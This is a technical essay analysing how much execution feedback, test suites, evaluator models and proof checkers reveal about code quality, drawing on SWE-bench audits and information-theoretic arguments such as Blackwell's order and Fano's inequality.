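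The cognitive scientists David Kirsh and Paul Maglio coined the term *epistemic action* for an action that uncovers information or makes it easier to use. Running a program can do either. *Before Agents Decide* (2026) illustrates the term with a Rubik's Cube. Someone holding the whole cube may turn it around just to make the next move easier to see. An agent whose interface shows only one face at a time must turn the cube to learn the colours on the others.

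### How to tell them apart

Information is missing if the same solution could differ in quality between two possible situations that agree on everything the reader has. For example, two users might type the same request but want different orders, or two databases might differ only in whether they contain booking 417. If no such pair exists, the run supplies only computation. To check this, one can imagine copying everything the reader has onto a computer with no network connection. If that computer could produce the verdict, given enough time, only computation is missing.

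Repeating the run is a weaker check. *Computing with Agentic Oracles* (2026) analyses systems that answer queries and shows when the distribution of replies depends on the query alone. This requires a single fixed hidden state, no influence from a changing environment, and a mechanism that stays the same between calls. If the distribution changes over time, something outside the query must affect it. But stable replies don't prove that the reader could have predicted them, since a secret test suite that never changes gives the same report on every run.

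The answer also depends on what the reader already knows. A model that has learned how Python's `tuple()` works can find the fault in the tuple exercise by computation alone. The error message provides new information when the fault involves a function in a private library the model has never seen. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) builds a benchmark on similar distinctions. Some of its tasks need a tool because the calculation is too large, and others because the execution trace is too long to follow. A third group consists of factual questions, and the hard ones use invented events and fictional entities that cannot appear in any training data.

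| What the run shows | What the reader lacked | Could more reasoning supply it? |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a self-contained program passes tests that the reader can see | Computation | Yes, given enough time |
| Whether a program passes secret tests | Information about the tests, and often computation too | Only as far as the task description implies the tests |
| Whether a booking exists | Information about the database | No |
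| How an undocumented private function behaves | Information about the library | No |

### What better models can and cannot fix

When a model has all the information that determines whether a solution is correct, its judgement is less accurate than execution only because it hasn't done the necessary computation, so better models can match execution. Having a model predict a program's output measures the difference fairly cleanly, because the source code and the input determine the answer.

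*Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* (2026) tested whether models could predict outputs and checkpoint states without running any code, using 400 cases from 371 Python and C++ programs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol answered 74.8% of the questions correctly at the high reasoning setting and 25.2% at the lowest. The program text was the same at both settings, so at the lowest setting the model was failing to use information it already had.

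With high reasoning, the model correctly predicted the final output in 93.0% of shorter runs and 77.0% of longer runs of the same programs. In one case, the longer input raised loop repetitions from 5 to 1,002. The longer inputs also changed the values and branches, so length may not explain the whole drop. On a routine from a widely used network-analysis library, the best of the seven model settings answered 6 of 120 questions and the other six answered none.

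On shorter programs, some models have nearly closed the gap. Spiess, Devanbu and Barr (2026), in *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?*, tested 14 models on CRUXEval, a benchmark of short Python functions, and found accuracies from 12.5% to 99.1%. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro both scored about 99%. But when the researchers changed the inputs, GPT-5.2 fell to 79.6% while Gemini 3 Pro scored 99.4%.

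Both models did much worse on inputs that made the program crash. GPT-5.2 predicted the right error 14.8% of the time and Gemini 3 Pro 48.6%. Spiess and colleagues suspect this was partly because the prompt asked for an output. A model judging its own program is likely to accept it if it expects a normal result where the program would crash.

Models can also learn to simulate programs. Meta trained its Code World Model (*CWM*, 2025) on line-by-line records of Python programs running. *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* reports that adding these records to the training of a smaller version raised its CRUXEval score from 44.6% to 73.9%.

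Even a model that simulates programs perfectly would often do better to run them. If a million-step program has no shortcut, the model has to work through a million steps, which takes far more computation than running the program on an ordinary computer. Finzi and colleagues found a related trade-off with rule 54. With enough compute, a model that worked through the intermediate rows did better than one that predicted the final row directly, but with less compute it did worse.

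When information is missing, better simulation can't raise prediction accuracy above a certain limit. In the customer list example, even an ideal reader can predict the result of the user's private test only 80% of the time.

Menet, Hersche and colleagues (2026), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Test-Driven Code Generation*, derive a similar limit for models that revise their code over several rounds. They split the reward for a solution into a part that execution can reveal and a hidden part that depends on what the user wanted. Regret is the shortfall from the best possible solution. Under their assumptions, which treat the model as an idealised learner, the expected total regret over T rounds is at most

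β√(T · Γ_T) + T · Δ

Γ_T is the accumulated uncertainty about the observable part, and β depends on the number of possible solutions. If Γ_T levels off, the first term's contribution per round shrinks towards zero. Δ is the loss per round from ambiguity in the task description, and it stays the same however often the model runs its own tests.

To estimate Δ, Menet and colleagues compared feedback from a benchmark's real tests with feedback from tests the model wrote itself. After ten rounds with Qwen3-235B, the success rate with real tests was 30.68 percentage points higher on BigCodeBenchHard, which contains difficult Python tasks, and 16.08 points higher on a set of quantum programming tasks. The difference was about zero on LeetCodeDataset, where the descriptions usually include sample inputs and outputs. With MiniMax-M2.7, the difference was 5.26 points on SWE-bench Verified, which uses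 real software issues.

These differences probably overstate how much information is missing. GPT-OSS-120B and MiniMax-M2.1 gained almost nothing from their own tests, although they had the same descriptions as Qwen3-235B. Ambiguity in the descriptions can't explain why some models did worse than others, so part of the gap must come from weak test writing, which a better model could fix.

Menet and colleagues also estimated Δ without the real tests, by measuring how often two of the model's late solutions behaved differently. The estimates were 27.07% on BigCodeBenchHard and 11.66% on the quantum tasks, somewhat below the figures from the real tests. They suggest that a coding assistant could ask the user what they meant when the estimate is high.

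## When tests do not settle quality

Tests can miss a fault or reject a valid program, so Theorem 3.5(a) can hold for test-defined quality, Q_T, but fail for intended quality, Q*, even when the task and report are the same.

### What the errors cost

Suppose a model writes 1,000 solutions and 600 of them do what the user wanted, so H(Q*) is 0.971 bits. All 600 pass the tests, but 80 of the 400 wrong solutions also pass, so the false acceptance rate α is 20%.

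The theorem still holds for Q_T. The tests pass 680 of the 1,000 solutions, so H(Q_T) is 0.904 bits, and the report supplies all of it. For Q*, a failing report leaves no doubt, because all 320 failing solutions are wrong. A passing solution has a 600/680 chance of being correct, or 88.2%, which leaves 0.523 bits of uncertainty. On average,

H(Q* | e) = 0.68 × 0.523 + 0.32 × 0 = 0.355 bits

The report therefore supplies 0.616 bits about Q*, or about 63% of H(Q*).

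Now suppose the tests catch every wrong solution but spuriously fail 5% of the correct ones, perhaps because the machine sometimes runs out of memory. Then 570 solutions pass, and all of them are correct. Of the 430 that fail, 30 are correct, so a failing solution has a 7.0% chance of being correct, which leaves 0.365 bits:

H(Q* | e) = 0.57 × 0 + 0.43 × 0.365 = 0.157 bits

This report supplies 0.814 bits, or about 84% of H(Q*).

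Most of the gap between 63% and 84% comes from the size of the error rates. Tests whose only mistake was to accept 5% of the wrong solutions would supply 87%. But rerunning solutions helps only with chance failures. If a correct solution fails by chance 5% of the time, independently on each run, it fails three runs in a row about once in 8,000 cases. A user who runs each solution up to three times and accepts any pass therefore recovers 99.9% of H(Q*). The incomplete tests would accept the same 80 wrong solutions every time.

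### The tests in the DIANOIA experiments

Yang and colleagues recognise that incomplete test suites break the theorem's condition. In the later version of the proof, they write that execution with such a suite counts only as pseudo-verification, their term for model-based evaluation. They nevertheless hold that the benchmarks MBPP and BFCL-SP meet the condition as they ran them. BFCL-SP consists of 400 tasks from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard in which a model must write a correct call to a Python function.

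On MBPP, the same tests appear at three stages. First, the models that propose solutions are instructed to read the test cases and inspect each `assert`, a Python line that raises an error unless a condition is true. The system then runs the proposals on the tests and sends the results to a reviewer and to a synthesiser, the model that writes the final program. The synthesiser's prompt describes each `assert` as "the ground truth". Finally, a program counts as correct if it passes all the provided tests.

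With this arrangement, the feedback determines the score by construction, so I(Q_T; e) = H(Q_T). The only obvious way this could fail is if a slow machine happened to exceed the 60-second time limit, but MBPP exercises are short, so correct solutions should rarely come near it.

The experiment provides no separate evidence about Q*. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) audits how 33 studies tested code changes. It mainly distinguishes checks that are visible while a system searches for a solution from evidence reserved for the final assessment. The MBPP experiments reserve no such evidence. DIANOIA's reported accuracy of 84.6% is the share of exercises on which the final program passed tests the system had already seen, so a program fitted to those tests would score as well as one that works generally.

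In the tuple exercise, a reviewer model read the passing proposal that would crash on an empty tuple and commented that no test covered this case. The synthesiser then added a line that returns an empty list. For a user who cares about empty tuples, that line made a wrong program correct, but it could not raise the benchmark score because the version without it also passes.

The claim about BFCL-SP is more doubtful because it may fail even when quality is defined by the tests. The system receives mocked API responses as feedback while it works, but the final score is based on comparing its call with the expected function schema and parameter types. The feedback determines the score only if any two calls that get the same mocked response also get the same score.

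Suppose the expected call passes a date as text, but the mock returns the same weather forecast when the date is a number. The call with a number is wrong by the final score, but it gets the same feedback as a correct call. DIANOIA's synthesis loop stops as soon as a report's success flag is true, so it could stop at the wrong call.

The mock may instead check each call against the schema before it replies, in which case the feedback could determine the score. The paper's summary of the benchmark mentions schema validation, but its description of the protocol separates the mocked responses from the final check. Comparing the logged responses with the final scores could show whether the feedback determines the score.

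### Tests that accept wrong programs

In 2023, the EvalPlus project demonstrated the problem on short functions. It expanded the test suite of HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 Python exercises, to about 80 times its original size. Many programs that had passed the original tests failed the larger suite.

More recent audits concern agents that repair large codebases, and most use SWE-bench or one of its successors. SWE-bench takes resolved issues from 12 open-source Python projects. A model receives the text of an issue and the code from before the fix, and writes a patch (a set of changes to the code). Hidden tests then check the patch. Some fail on the old code and should pass once the issue is fixed, while others already pass and should continue to. SWE-bench Verified is a subset of 500 tasks that software engineers screened in 2024 for faulty tests and unclear descriptions.

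*SWE-ABS* (2026) gives two reasons a wrong patch can pass its tests. In a coverage gap, no test runs the affected code. In a semantic blind spot, a test runs the code but checks too little, for example by confirming that a sorted list has the right length without checking its order.

Estimates of how often wrong patches pass the tests use different denominators. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) describes a manual analysis of 251 patches from SWE-Agent with GPT-4, in which 12.75% of all patches were wrong but passed. It also cites a study of three systems on SWE-bench Verified, in which 7.8% of the passing patches were wrong.

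Wu and colleagues give counts that match the 7.8% figure. In a study called PatchDiff, 68 of 877 passing patches failed a broader set of tests. The researchers also looked for inputs on which a patch behaved differently from the developers' fix. They inspected 77 suspicious patches by hand, judged 22 incorrect and 4 correct, and could not decide about the other 51. Where an issue doesn't specify what should happen in some case, even a careful reader with both patches may be unable to work out Q*.

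α is the share of wrong patches that pass, which neither percentage measures. Calculating it from the 7.8% figure also requires the agent's pass rate. Suppose an agent writes 1,000 patches, 500 pass, and every failing patch is wrong. Then 39 of the passing patches are wrong, and α is 39/539, or about 7%. If 900 patches pass instead, about 70 of them are wrong and only 100 patches fail, so α is about 41%. When a strong agent writes few wrong patches, the share of passing patches that are wrong can therefore be small even if the test suite is weak.

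Formal specifications give a higher estimate. In *SWE-Proof*, Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026) wrote a precise mathematical description of the required behaviour for every task in SWE-bench Verified, then found inputs on which 26.8% of Claude Opus 4.8's passing patches violated it. This figure probably overestimates the share of wrong patches, because they counted departures from the behaviour of the developers' fix as errors, and PatchDiff's undecided cases suggest that some departures are harmless. The 7.8% is probably too low, because the broader tests are also incomplete. The two studies also used different models, so the figures aren't lower and upper bounds on a single true rate.

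Another approach is to ask the people who maintain the code. For *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR, a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, recruited four maintainers from three of the SWE-bench projects. They reviewed 296 pull requests (proposed code changes) written by AI models and 47 human-written ones that the projects had already merged. The maintainers did not know which changes came from a model, and they accepted only 68% of the human-written ones.

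METR treated this 68% as a perfect score. Before that adjustment, the models' merge rate was about 35 percentage points below their test score. After it, the gap was about 24 points, and METR concluded that roughly half of the passing changes would not be merged.

Maintainers could reject a passing patch because it left the issue unsolved or broke other code, but also because it was verbose or ignored the project's conventions, so these figures don't mean that half of the passing patches fail to fix the issue. Patches rejected only for the last two reasons may be good enough for someone who wants a working program, but not for someone who wants code the project will accept. Q* depends on which of these the user wants, and the tests checked only behaviour.

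The projects had already accepted all of the human-written changes, so the 68% baseline means that nearly a third of those changes got a different verdict the second time. The human judgement that researchers use to estimate Q* is therefore also noisy, and comparing tests with a single reviewer will count some of the reviewer's errors as errors of the tests.

Faults in the harness can also let wrong patches through. Wu and colleagues describe an audit that re-ran archived patches from early program-repair systems and found that some did not pass the tests as intended. In experiments on PHP, the patched interpreter was used to help judge its own tests, so a fault in the interpreter could affect the verdict on that same fault.

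### Tests that reject correct programs

In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, which it had helped create. It explained the decision in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), after auditing 138 tasks that its o3 model failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of the 138.

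In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required implementation details that a correct solution need not share. One task is to make a diagram tool read Python's type hints. Its tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the task description never mentions. A patch that reads the hints correctly but uses another function name fails with an import error before any test of its behaviour can run.

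In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description left out. The developers of SymPy, a mathematics library, once fixed three issues with a function that finds roots in modular arithmetic. The benchmark's task describes only one, but its tests cover all three. Models often fixed the described issue and failed the tests for the other two.

The 59.4% applies only to the audited tasks, which OpenAI chose because a strong model struggled with them. It amounts to 82 tasks, or about 16% of the benchmark, and there may be more among the unaudited tasks. METR found far fewer wrongful rejections. Maintainers in its study reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and found a valid patch for one issue. That sample is small, and METR did not select tasks that strong models struggled with.

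Contamination was OpenAI's other reason for dropping the benchmark. The tasks and their solutions are public, and models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could reproduce parts of them. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. One requires an `edit_only` parameter that the description doesn't ask for, but the model recalled in its reasoning that the Django web framework had added it around version 4.1. On a task like that, a pass may be better evidence of what a model remembers than of whether it can solve the issue as described.

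OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark with longer tasks, as a replacement. It withdrew the recommendation after a similar audit, reported in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as possibly faulty. AI agents working with a researcher confirmed 200 of these as broken, while panels of five engineers confirmed 249. Overall, OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a separate audit of the whole set, classified 15–24% of the tasks as unsolvable because of ambiguity or overly narrow tests.

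In SWE-bench Pro, OpenAI found strict tests and vague or misleading prompts, which can cause correct solutions to fail, as well as tests with too little coverage, which can let incorrect solutions pass. The agents named insufficient coverage as the main fault in 4.1% of all tasks, and the engineers in 9.4%.

The best score on SWE-bench Pro also shows that models can pass some broken tasks. Frontier models went from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, even a model that solved every sound task would have to pass about a third of the broken ones to reach 80.3%. Weak tests may have let some incomplete fixes through, and in other cases models may have guessed or remembered unstated requirements.

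Making a test suite stricter can catch faults that the old tests missed, but tests written around a particular fix may also reject valid alternatives. Such alternatives are common. Wu and colleagues cite a study in which 45 of 177 patches judged correct differed in their code from the developers' version. The table shows how two invented revisions of the incomplete suite would perform on the earlier example, in which 600 of 1,000 solutions are correct.

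| Test suite | False acceptance rate α | False rejection rate β | I(Q*; e) | Share of H(Q*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 20% | 0% | 0.616 bits | 63% |
| Stricter, fails a few valid solutions | 5% | 5% | 0.690 bits | 71% |
| Stricter, fails more valid solutions | 5% | 10% | 0.594 bits | 61% |

A 10% false rejection rate more than cancels the large gain from cutting false acceptances from 20% to 5%. A bank might still prefer the strictest suite, since bits don't measure how much harm each mistake does. *SWE-ABS* describes a way to limit the trade-off by generating plausible wrong patches and writing tests that reject them, without making the tests depend on details specific to the developers' fix.

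### Verdicts that change between runs

A flaky test passes on some runs and fails on others even though the code is unchanged. Common causes are time limits, network connections and code that depends on the order of events. Results can also change when the same program runs on a different machine. OpenAI notes that some tests in the original SWE-bench could fail spuriously depending on the operating system or Python version.

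Screening has not removed the problem completely. The research group Epoch AI scores models on only 484 of the 500 tasks, the ones it has validated on its own infrastructure, according to its *SWE-bench Verified* page. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, from the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), documents the hardware behind its results because infrastructure may affect scores. CAIS also found and fixed faults in Harbor, the evaluation framework it used, during its first large runs.

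Epoch AI's 3.2% is the share of tasks that one organisation left out, whereas β is the share of correct solutions that fail, so the 3.2% can't replace the 5% in the earlier calculation. It also isn't a flakiness rate, because a task may give the same wrong verdict on every run in one environment and the right verdict on every run in another.

Repeating a run helps with only some unstable verdicts. In the notation for tool calls, the feedback is e = E(τ, w), where w now stands for the machine and its installed software. Running a solution ten times on one machine tests for random variation, but w stays mostly the same. Running a solution already known to be correct is a better check on the environment. If the developers' own fix fails, the fault probably lies in the setup or the tests. Ma and colleagues apply this check to every task before accepting it into *SWE-Proof*.

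Accepting a solution that passes any of several runs worked in the earlier example because no wrong solution ever passed. But if a wrong solution has a 5% chance of passing a run by luck, perhaps because its fault appears only when two processes finish in a certain order, three runs raise its chance of being accepted to 14%. Repetition then reduces false rejections but increases false acceptances.

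An apparent test result may not reflect a real outcome, because the test may be missing from the run or the program that reads the log may misread it. Wu and colleagues recommend keeping each test's name and outcome along with the diagnostic logs, so that an auditor can tell a completed pass from a skipped test. If the harness reports only an overall pass or fail, a reader of the report can't make that distinction.

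### Proof checkers and what they leave open

Proof checkers give the strongest verdicts. Lean is a programming language in which users can state a theorem and write a proof that a computer can check. Freer and Subramanian (2026), in *Lean*, describe its design as a small trusted kernel that checks untrusted proofs. The proof can come from a person or from a model that often makes mistakes, because only the kernel has to be right.

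A kernel's verdict on whether a proof of a formal statement is valid meets the theorem's condition about as well as any real verifier can. The same proof gets the same verdict on every run, and an accepted proof shows that the formal statement follows from its axioms. The statement can cover infinitely many inputs, which no finite test suite can do. For the verdict to be reliable, the proof must not use `sorry`, a Lean keyword that stands in for a missing proof, and any axioms its author added must be true.

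A valid proof doesn't show that the statement means what its author intended. In ordinary mathematics, no number has zero as its reciprocal. In Lean's standard mathematical library, 1/0 equals 0 by convention, so Lean will accept a proof that such a number exists. The convention is harmless to those who know it, but someone who wrote the formal statement with ordinary division in mind would have proved something other than what they meant.

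Software specifications have the same weakness. One task in *SWE-Proof* concerns Matplotlib, a library for drawing graphs, which cut off parts of certain histograms because it calculated the plot's boundaries from a simplified set of points. Ma and colleagues' specification requires the boundaries to form a box that contains every point, with at least one point touching each side. Without the second requirement, a program could satisfy the specification by always returning an enormous box. The kernel would accept a proof that this program was correct, even though the histogram would be far too small on the graph.

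Ma and colleagues often found this sort of fault when Claude Opus 4.8 had to write its own specifications. They report that only 56% of the specifications passed their audit, and that those that failed usually constrained only part of the required behaviour. The exact pass rate is uncertain, because they also report that 51% of the specifications failed on tasks the model resolved and 92% on tasks it didn't. With about 85% of tasks resolved, those rates imply that only about 43% passed. On either figure, a large share of the specifications did not capture what the task required.

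Proofs about real software also depend on two links between the formal model and the code. SWE-bench projects are in Python, but the proofs in *SWE-Proof* are about a version of the patch written in a language the verifier can handle. They apply to the Python patch only if the two versions behave alike. The proofs also rely on axioms about existing functions that the patch calls. Ma and colleagues checked both links with tests, which have the usual limits. For the first link, they compared a runnable copy of the formal version with the real code on at least 100,000 generated inputs.

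Researchers can search for mismatches between a specification and an informal request, though no proof can establish that the two match. Ma and colleagues required the old, faulty code to fail each specification, then changed single operators in the correct version to see whether the altered programs failed too. AI auditors also tried to write a wrong program that the specification would accept and to find correct behaviour that it would reject. Ordinary tests can produce the same false acceptances and false rejections.

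Writing a good specification can be worth the effort. When Ma and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.8 correct specifications, the share of tasks it resolved rose from 85.0% to 95.1%. They had written these specifications with access to the developers' fixes and the hidden tests, so the model received details of the required behaviour that the issue text may have lacked. When the model had to write the specification itself from the issue, it did no better than with no specification.

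## Ranking the three kinds of feedback: what is proved and what is assumed

Yang and colleagues rank the three kinds of feedback, from self-judgement through model-based evaluation to execution, by how much they reveal about quality:

I(Q; σ) ≤ I(Q; σ_v) ≤ I(Q; e)

The paper's design advice follows the same order. A system should run the solution where it can, use a dedicated evaluator where it can't, and avoid relying on self-judgement alone. The advice is sensible, but the paper proves only part of the ranking. Even a correct ranking by bits can differ from a ranking by usefulness.

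### Which links have a proof

The right-hand link can be proved without any facts about evaluators. When execution feedback fully reveals quality, I(Q; e) equals H(Q), and no signal can provide more information about Q than H(Q). It follows that self-judgement can provide no more information than execution. Yang and colleagues also prove that self-judgement provides strictly less than H(Q) if it sometimes accepts wrong solutions and sometimes rejects correct ones.

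The February version has a second argument for ranking execution above self-judgement, but this one fails. It applies the data processing inequality on the grounds that a model writes its self-judgement from the solution, without seeing the execution results. That inequality compares a signal with its source, which here is the solution, so it shows only that I(Q; σ) ≤ I(Q; τ). It would place σ below e only if the model wrote its self-judgement from the execution report alone. The conclusion still holds under complete verification, because I(Q; e) and I(Q; τ) then both equal H(Q).

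Neither version proves the left-hand inequality. The February version states it as strict and gives two reasons, the evaluator's specialised prompt and its structured output. The later version weakens it to ≤ and says that whether it is strict is an empirical question. That is an improvement, but the weak inequality also needs a proof, and the proofs in the appendix never compare σ with σ_v.

A different prompt can make an evaluator worse. Suppose half of all solutions are correct and self-judgement is wrong 10% of the time on both correct and wrong solutions, so it supplies 0.531 bits of information about correctness. An evaluator prompted to look for faults might reject 40% of correct solutions and accept only 5% of wrong ones. It would then supply 0.281 bits, about half as much.

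Structured output doesn't rule this out. A verdict with a confidence score gives at least as much information as the same verdict alone, but the left-hand link compares two different verdicts, which the models gave under different prompts.

A designer could guarantee that the evaluator's report contains at least as much information as the self-judgement by showing the self-judgement to the evaluator and requiring the report to include a copy. Yang and colleagues do not describe such an arrangement.

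The gap matters most for mathematics. The February version states the whole chain for two mathematics benchmarks, GSM8K and AIME, but also states that no execution environment exists for them. With no e to compare against, only the unproved left-hand link has any practical use on those benchmarks.

### Blackwell's order

Copying the self-judgement into the report is a simple case of *garbling*. A signal Z is a garbling of a signal Y if someone who sees only Y could imitate Z by adding noise. The exact condition, given in *The Blackwell relation defines no lattice* (Bertschinger and Rauh, 2013), is that there is a signal Z′, drawn from Y without further access to Q, such that Z′ and Q have the same joint distribution as Z and Q.

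A decision problem consists of a prior for Q, a list of actions, and a reward that depends on the action and on Q. By David Blackwell's 1953 theorem, Y is at least as good as Z for every decision problem if and only if Z is a garbling of Y.

*Coarse-graining and the Blackwell Order* (Rauh, Banerjee and colleagues, 2017) explains that one direction of the theorem is easy to prove. If Z is a garbling of Y, a person with Y can add the noise and then follow the rule they would have used with Z. They earn the same reward on average as they would with Z, so having Y can't leave them worse off. The converse is much harder to prove.

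The theorem leads to a stronger form of the right-hand link. Suppose e reveals Q through a decoder g, and consider an evaluator that accepts 10% of wrong solutions and rejects 15% of correct ones. Someone with the test report can imitate this evaluator without consulting it:

- If the report decodes to "correct", they accept with probability 0.85.
- If it decodes to "incorrect", they accept with probability 0.1.

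The imitation has the same error rates as the evaluator, so the evaluator's verdict is a garbling of e. Any signal S can be imitated the same way, by computing q = g(e) and then drawing a value from P(S | Q = q). The imitation won't agree with the real evaluator on every solution, but this doesn't affect average reward, which depends only on how often each value of the signal occurs with each value of Q.

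A fully revealing report is therefore at least as good as any other signal for every decision whose reward depends only on the action and Q. Repair is different because the best edit depends on where the fault is. An evaluator that points to the faulty line may be more useful for repair than a bare "fail" from a perfect test suite.

By the data processing inequality, a garbling never supplies more bits than the original signal. So if one verifier is better than another in Blackwell's sense, it also has at least as much mutual information. The reverse doesn't hold, which means a higher rank by bits doesn't prove that an imperfect verifier is better in Blackwell's sense.

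### More bits, more mistakes

Suppose half of all solutions are correct. One evaluator is always right when it answers, but it abstains on 40% of solutions at random. The other always answers and is wrong 10% of the time, whether the solution is correct or incorrect.

The abstaining evaluator removes all uncertainty on 60% of solutions and none on the rest, so it supplies 0.6 bits. The evaluator that always answers supplies 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits, so the abstaining evaluator is better by mutual information.

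Suppose a user must accept or reject a single solution, and both kinds of mistake are equally bad. With the abstaining evaluator, the user has to guess on 40% of solutions and gets half of those guesses wrong, so the error rate is 20%. With the other evaluator, which supplies fewer bits, the error rate is 10%.

The result depends on how bad each kind of error is and on the pass rate. If accepting a wrong solution is more than three times as bad as rejecting a correct one, the abstaining evaluator is better even for a single solution, because the user can reject whenever it abstains. The abstaining evaluator is also better at pass rates above 75%, even if the two errors are equally bad. At a pass rate of 90%, a user who accepts whenever it abstains is wrong only 4% of the time. With the evaluator that always answers, the user is wrong 10% of the time, the same as if they accepted every solution.

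Choosing one solution from many also favours the abstaining evaluator. Aksu (2026), in *Odds Law*, gives a simple rule for what an acceptance is worth. It multiplies the odds that a candidate is correct (the chance that it is correct divided by the chance that it is wrong) by

(1 − β) / α

For the evaluator that always answers, this ratio is 0.9/0.1, or 9. At a pass rate of 50%, acceptance raises the odds that a candidate is correct from 1 to 9, which is a 90% chance. At a pass rate of 10%, it raises them only from 1/9 to 1, which is a 50% chance. Every candidate the abstaining evaluator accepts is correct, whatever the pass rate.

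The table shows how often the user picks a correct candidate with each evaluator at a pass rate of 50%, if the candidates and the evaluator's errors are independent. The user picks a candidate that the evaluator called correct. If there is none, the user picks one on which the evaluator abstained, or any candidate if it abstained on none.

| Number of candidates | Evaluator that abstains | Evaluator that always answers | Perfect verifier |
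|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 2 | 71.0% | 70.0% | 75.0% |
| 3 | 81.5% | 80.0% | 87.5% |
| 5 | 91.5% | 87.5% | 96.9% |
| 10 | 98.6% | 89.9% | 99.9% |

With the evaluator that always answers, success can't rise above 90%, however many candidates there are. The abstaining evaluator has no such limit, because each extra candidate is another chance of an acceptance that is certain to be correct. This assumes that it abstains at random. If it abstained on every candidate for some hard tasks, extra candidates would not help with those tasks. The abstaining evaluator also accepts less often, so a user who generates candidates until one is accepted needs 3.3 on average, compared with 2 for the evaluator that always answers.

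Since each evaluator is better for some decisions, neither is a garbling of the other. Bertschinger and Rauh show that when Q has two values, decisions with only two actions are enough to test whether one is a garbling of the other. If one verifier is at least as good as another for accepting or rejecting, under every prior and every loss function, it is at least as good for every other decision about Q. This can fail when Q has three or more levels of quality.

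Checking bits at every pass rate would not have caught the problem, because the abstaining evaluator supplies more at each one, for example 0.281 bits against 0.211 at a pass rate of 90%. A signal with this property is *more capable* than the other, but Rauh and colleagues stress that a more capable signal isn't necessarily better in Blackwell's sense.

They also give an example in which the signal that supplies more bits leads to a lower expected reward. A hidden state has three possible values, and in one of them the reward is zero whatever the agent does. One signal is good at detecting that state, while the other is better at separating the two states where the agent's action affects the reward. Their probabilities imply that the first signal supplies 0.656 bits and the second 0.311. The best expected reward is 3/8 with the first signal and 1/2 with the second.

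### Which way Fano's inequality points

Yang and colleagues need a link from bits to accuracy, because their theory is about how often a system ends up with a correct solution. They use Fano's inequality, a standard result about guessing from incomplete information. Let P_e* be the lowest error rate that any rule can achieve when it guesses Q from a signal S. For a two-valued Q, the inequality says

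H(Q | S) ≤ H_b(P_e*)

where H_b(x) is the entropy of a two-valued quantity with probabilities x and 1 − x. It sets a minimum error rate. If much uncertainty remains after the signal, no rule can guess well. It doesn't say that guesses will be good when little uncertainty remains.

A bound in the other direction also exists. When a user guesses after seeing a signal and has a chance m of being wrong, the uncertainty at that point is H_b(m), which is at least 2m for any m up to one half. Averaging over all values of the signal gives

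P_e* ≤ H(Q | S) / 2

The two evaluators in the example sit at opposite ends of the range that these bounds allow.

| Evaluator | H(Q \| S) | Lowest error the bounds allow | Highest error the bounds allow | Actual error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstains on 40% | 0.400 bits | 7.9% | 20.0% | 20.0% |
| Always answers, 10% wrong | 0.469 bits | 10.0% | 23.5% | 10.0% |

The February version states that P_e* ≤ H(Q | S) and calls this Fano's inequality. The statement is true, and would still be true with the right-hand side halved, but it gives an upper bound on the error, while Fano's inequality gives a lower bound. The derivation also relies on the false claim that H_b(p) ≤ 2p. At p = 0.1, for example, H_b(p) is 0.469 and 2p is 0.2.

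The later version states Fano's inequality correctly and then misapplies it. Its corollary argues that execution feedback must allow fewer errors than self-judgement because

H_b(P_e*(e)) ≤ H(Q | e) < H(Q | σ) ≤ H_b(P_e*(σ))

The last step is Fano's inequality, but the first step reverses it. For a counterexample, let e be the abstaining evaluator and σ the other one. The middle step holds, since 0.400 is less than 0.469, but the first would require 0.722 ≤ 0.400. The argument would then imply that the abstaining evaluator allows fewer errors, when it actually allows twice as many.

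The mistake is harmless for a fully revealing report, because H(Q | e) and the error rate are both zero and the first step becomes 0 ≤ 0. The step also holds when every verdict leaves the same chance of error, as with the evaluator that always answers. It fails outside such cases, and there is no reason to expect real evaluators to be among them. Yet the February version applies its bits-to-accuracy argument to evaluator models, inferring better selection from I(Q; σ_v) > I(Q; σ). That inference would not follow even if the left-hand link were proved.

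Another problem with the corollary is that the paper treats two different kinds of accuracy as the same quantity, η*. In the paper's decomposition of performance, η* is the best achievable chance that a system ends up with a correct solution, given that at least one of its K proposals is correct. In the lemma on Fano's inequality, η* is 1 − P_e*, the best achievable accuracy when judging a single solution.

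An evaluator that is worse at judging single solutions can be better at choosing among several. With three proposals, the paper's usual number, and a pass rate of 50%, at least one proposal is correct 87.5% of the time. In those cases, the abstaining evaluator leads to a correct choice 93.1% of the time and the other evaluator 91.4%. When judging single solutions, the abstaining evaluator is right 80% of the time and the other 90%.

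The difference is larger for a useless checker. At a pass rate of 10%, a checker that rejects everything classifies 90% of solutions correctly. But it doesn't help the user choose among three proposals, so the user has to pick at random and finds a correct one only 37% of the time when at least one of the three is correct. Perfect feedback scores 100% on both measures, so confusing them is also harmless in the one case that the theorem covers.

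### When an evaluator beats the tests

The proof of the right-hand link assumes that the report reveals quality. An incomplete test suite doesn't reveal intended quality, Q*, and the order can then reverse.

The earlier suite passes every correct solution but also 20% of wrong ones. When 60% of solutions are correct, it supplies about 63% of H(Q*). An evaluator that is wrong 5% of the time on both correct and wrong solutions supplies 0.690 bits, or about 71%. If evaluators can be this accurate, the right-hand link is false for this suite.

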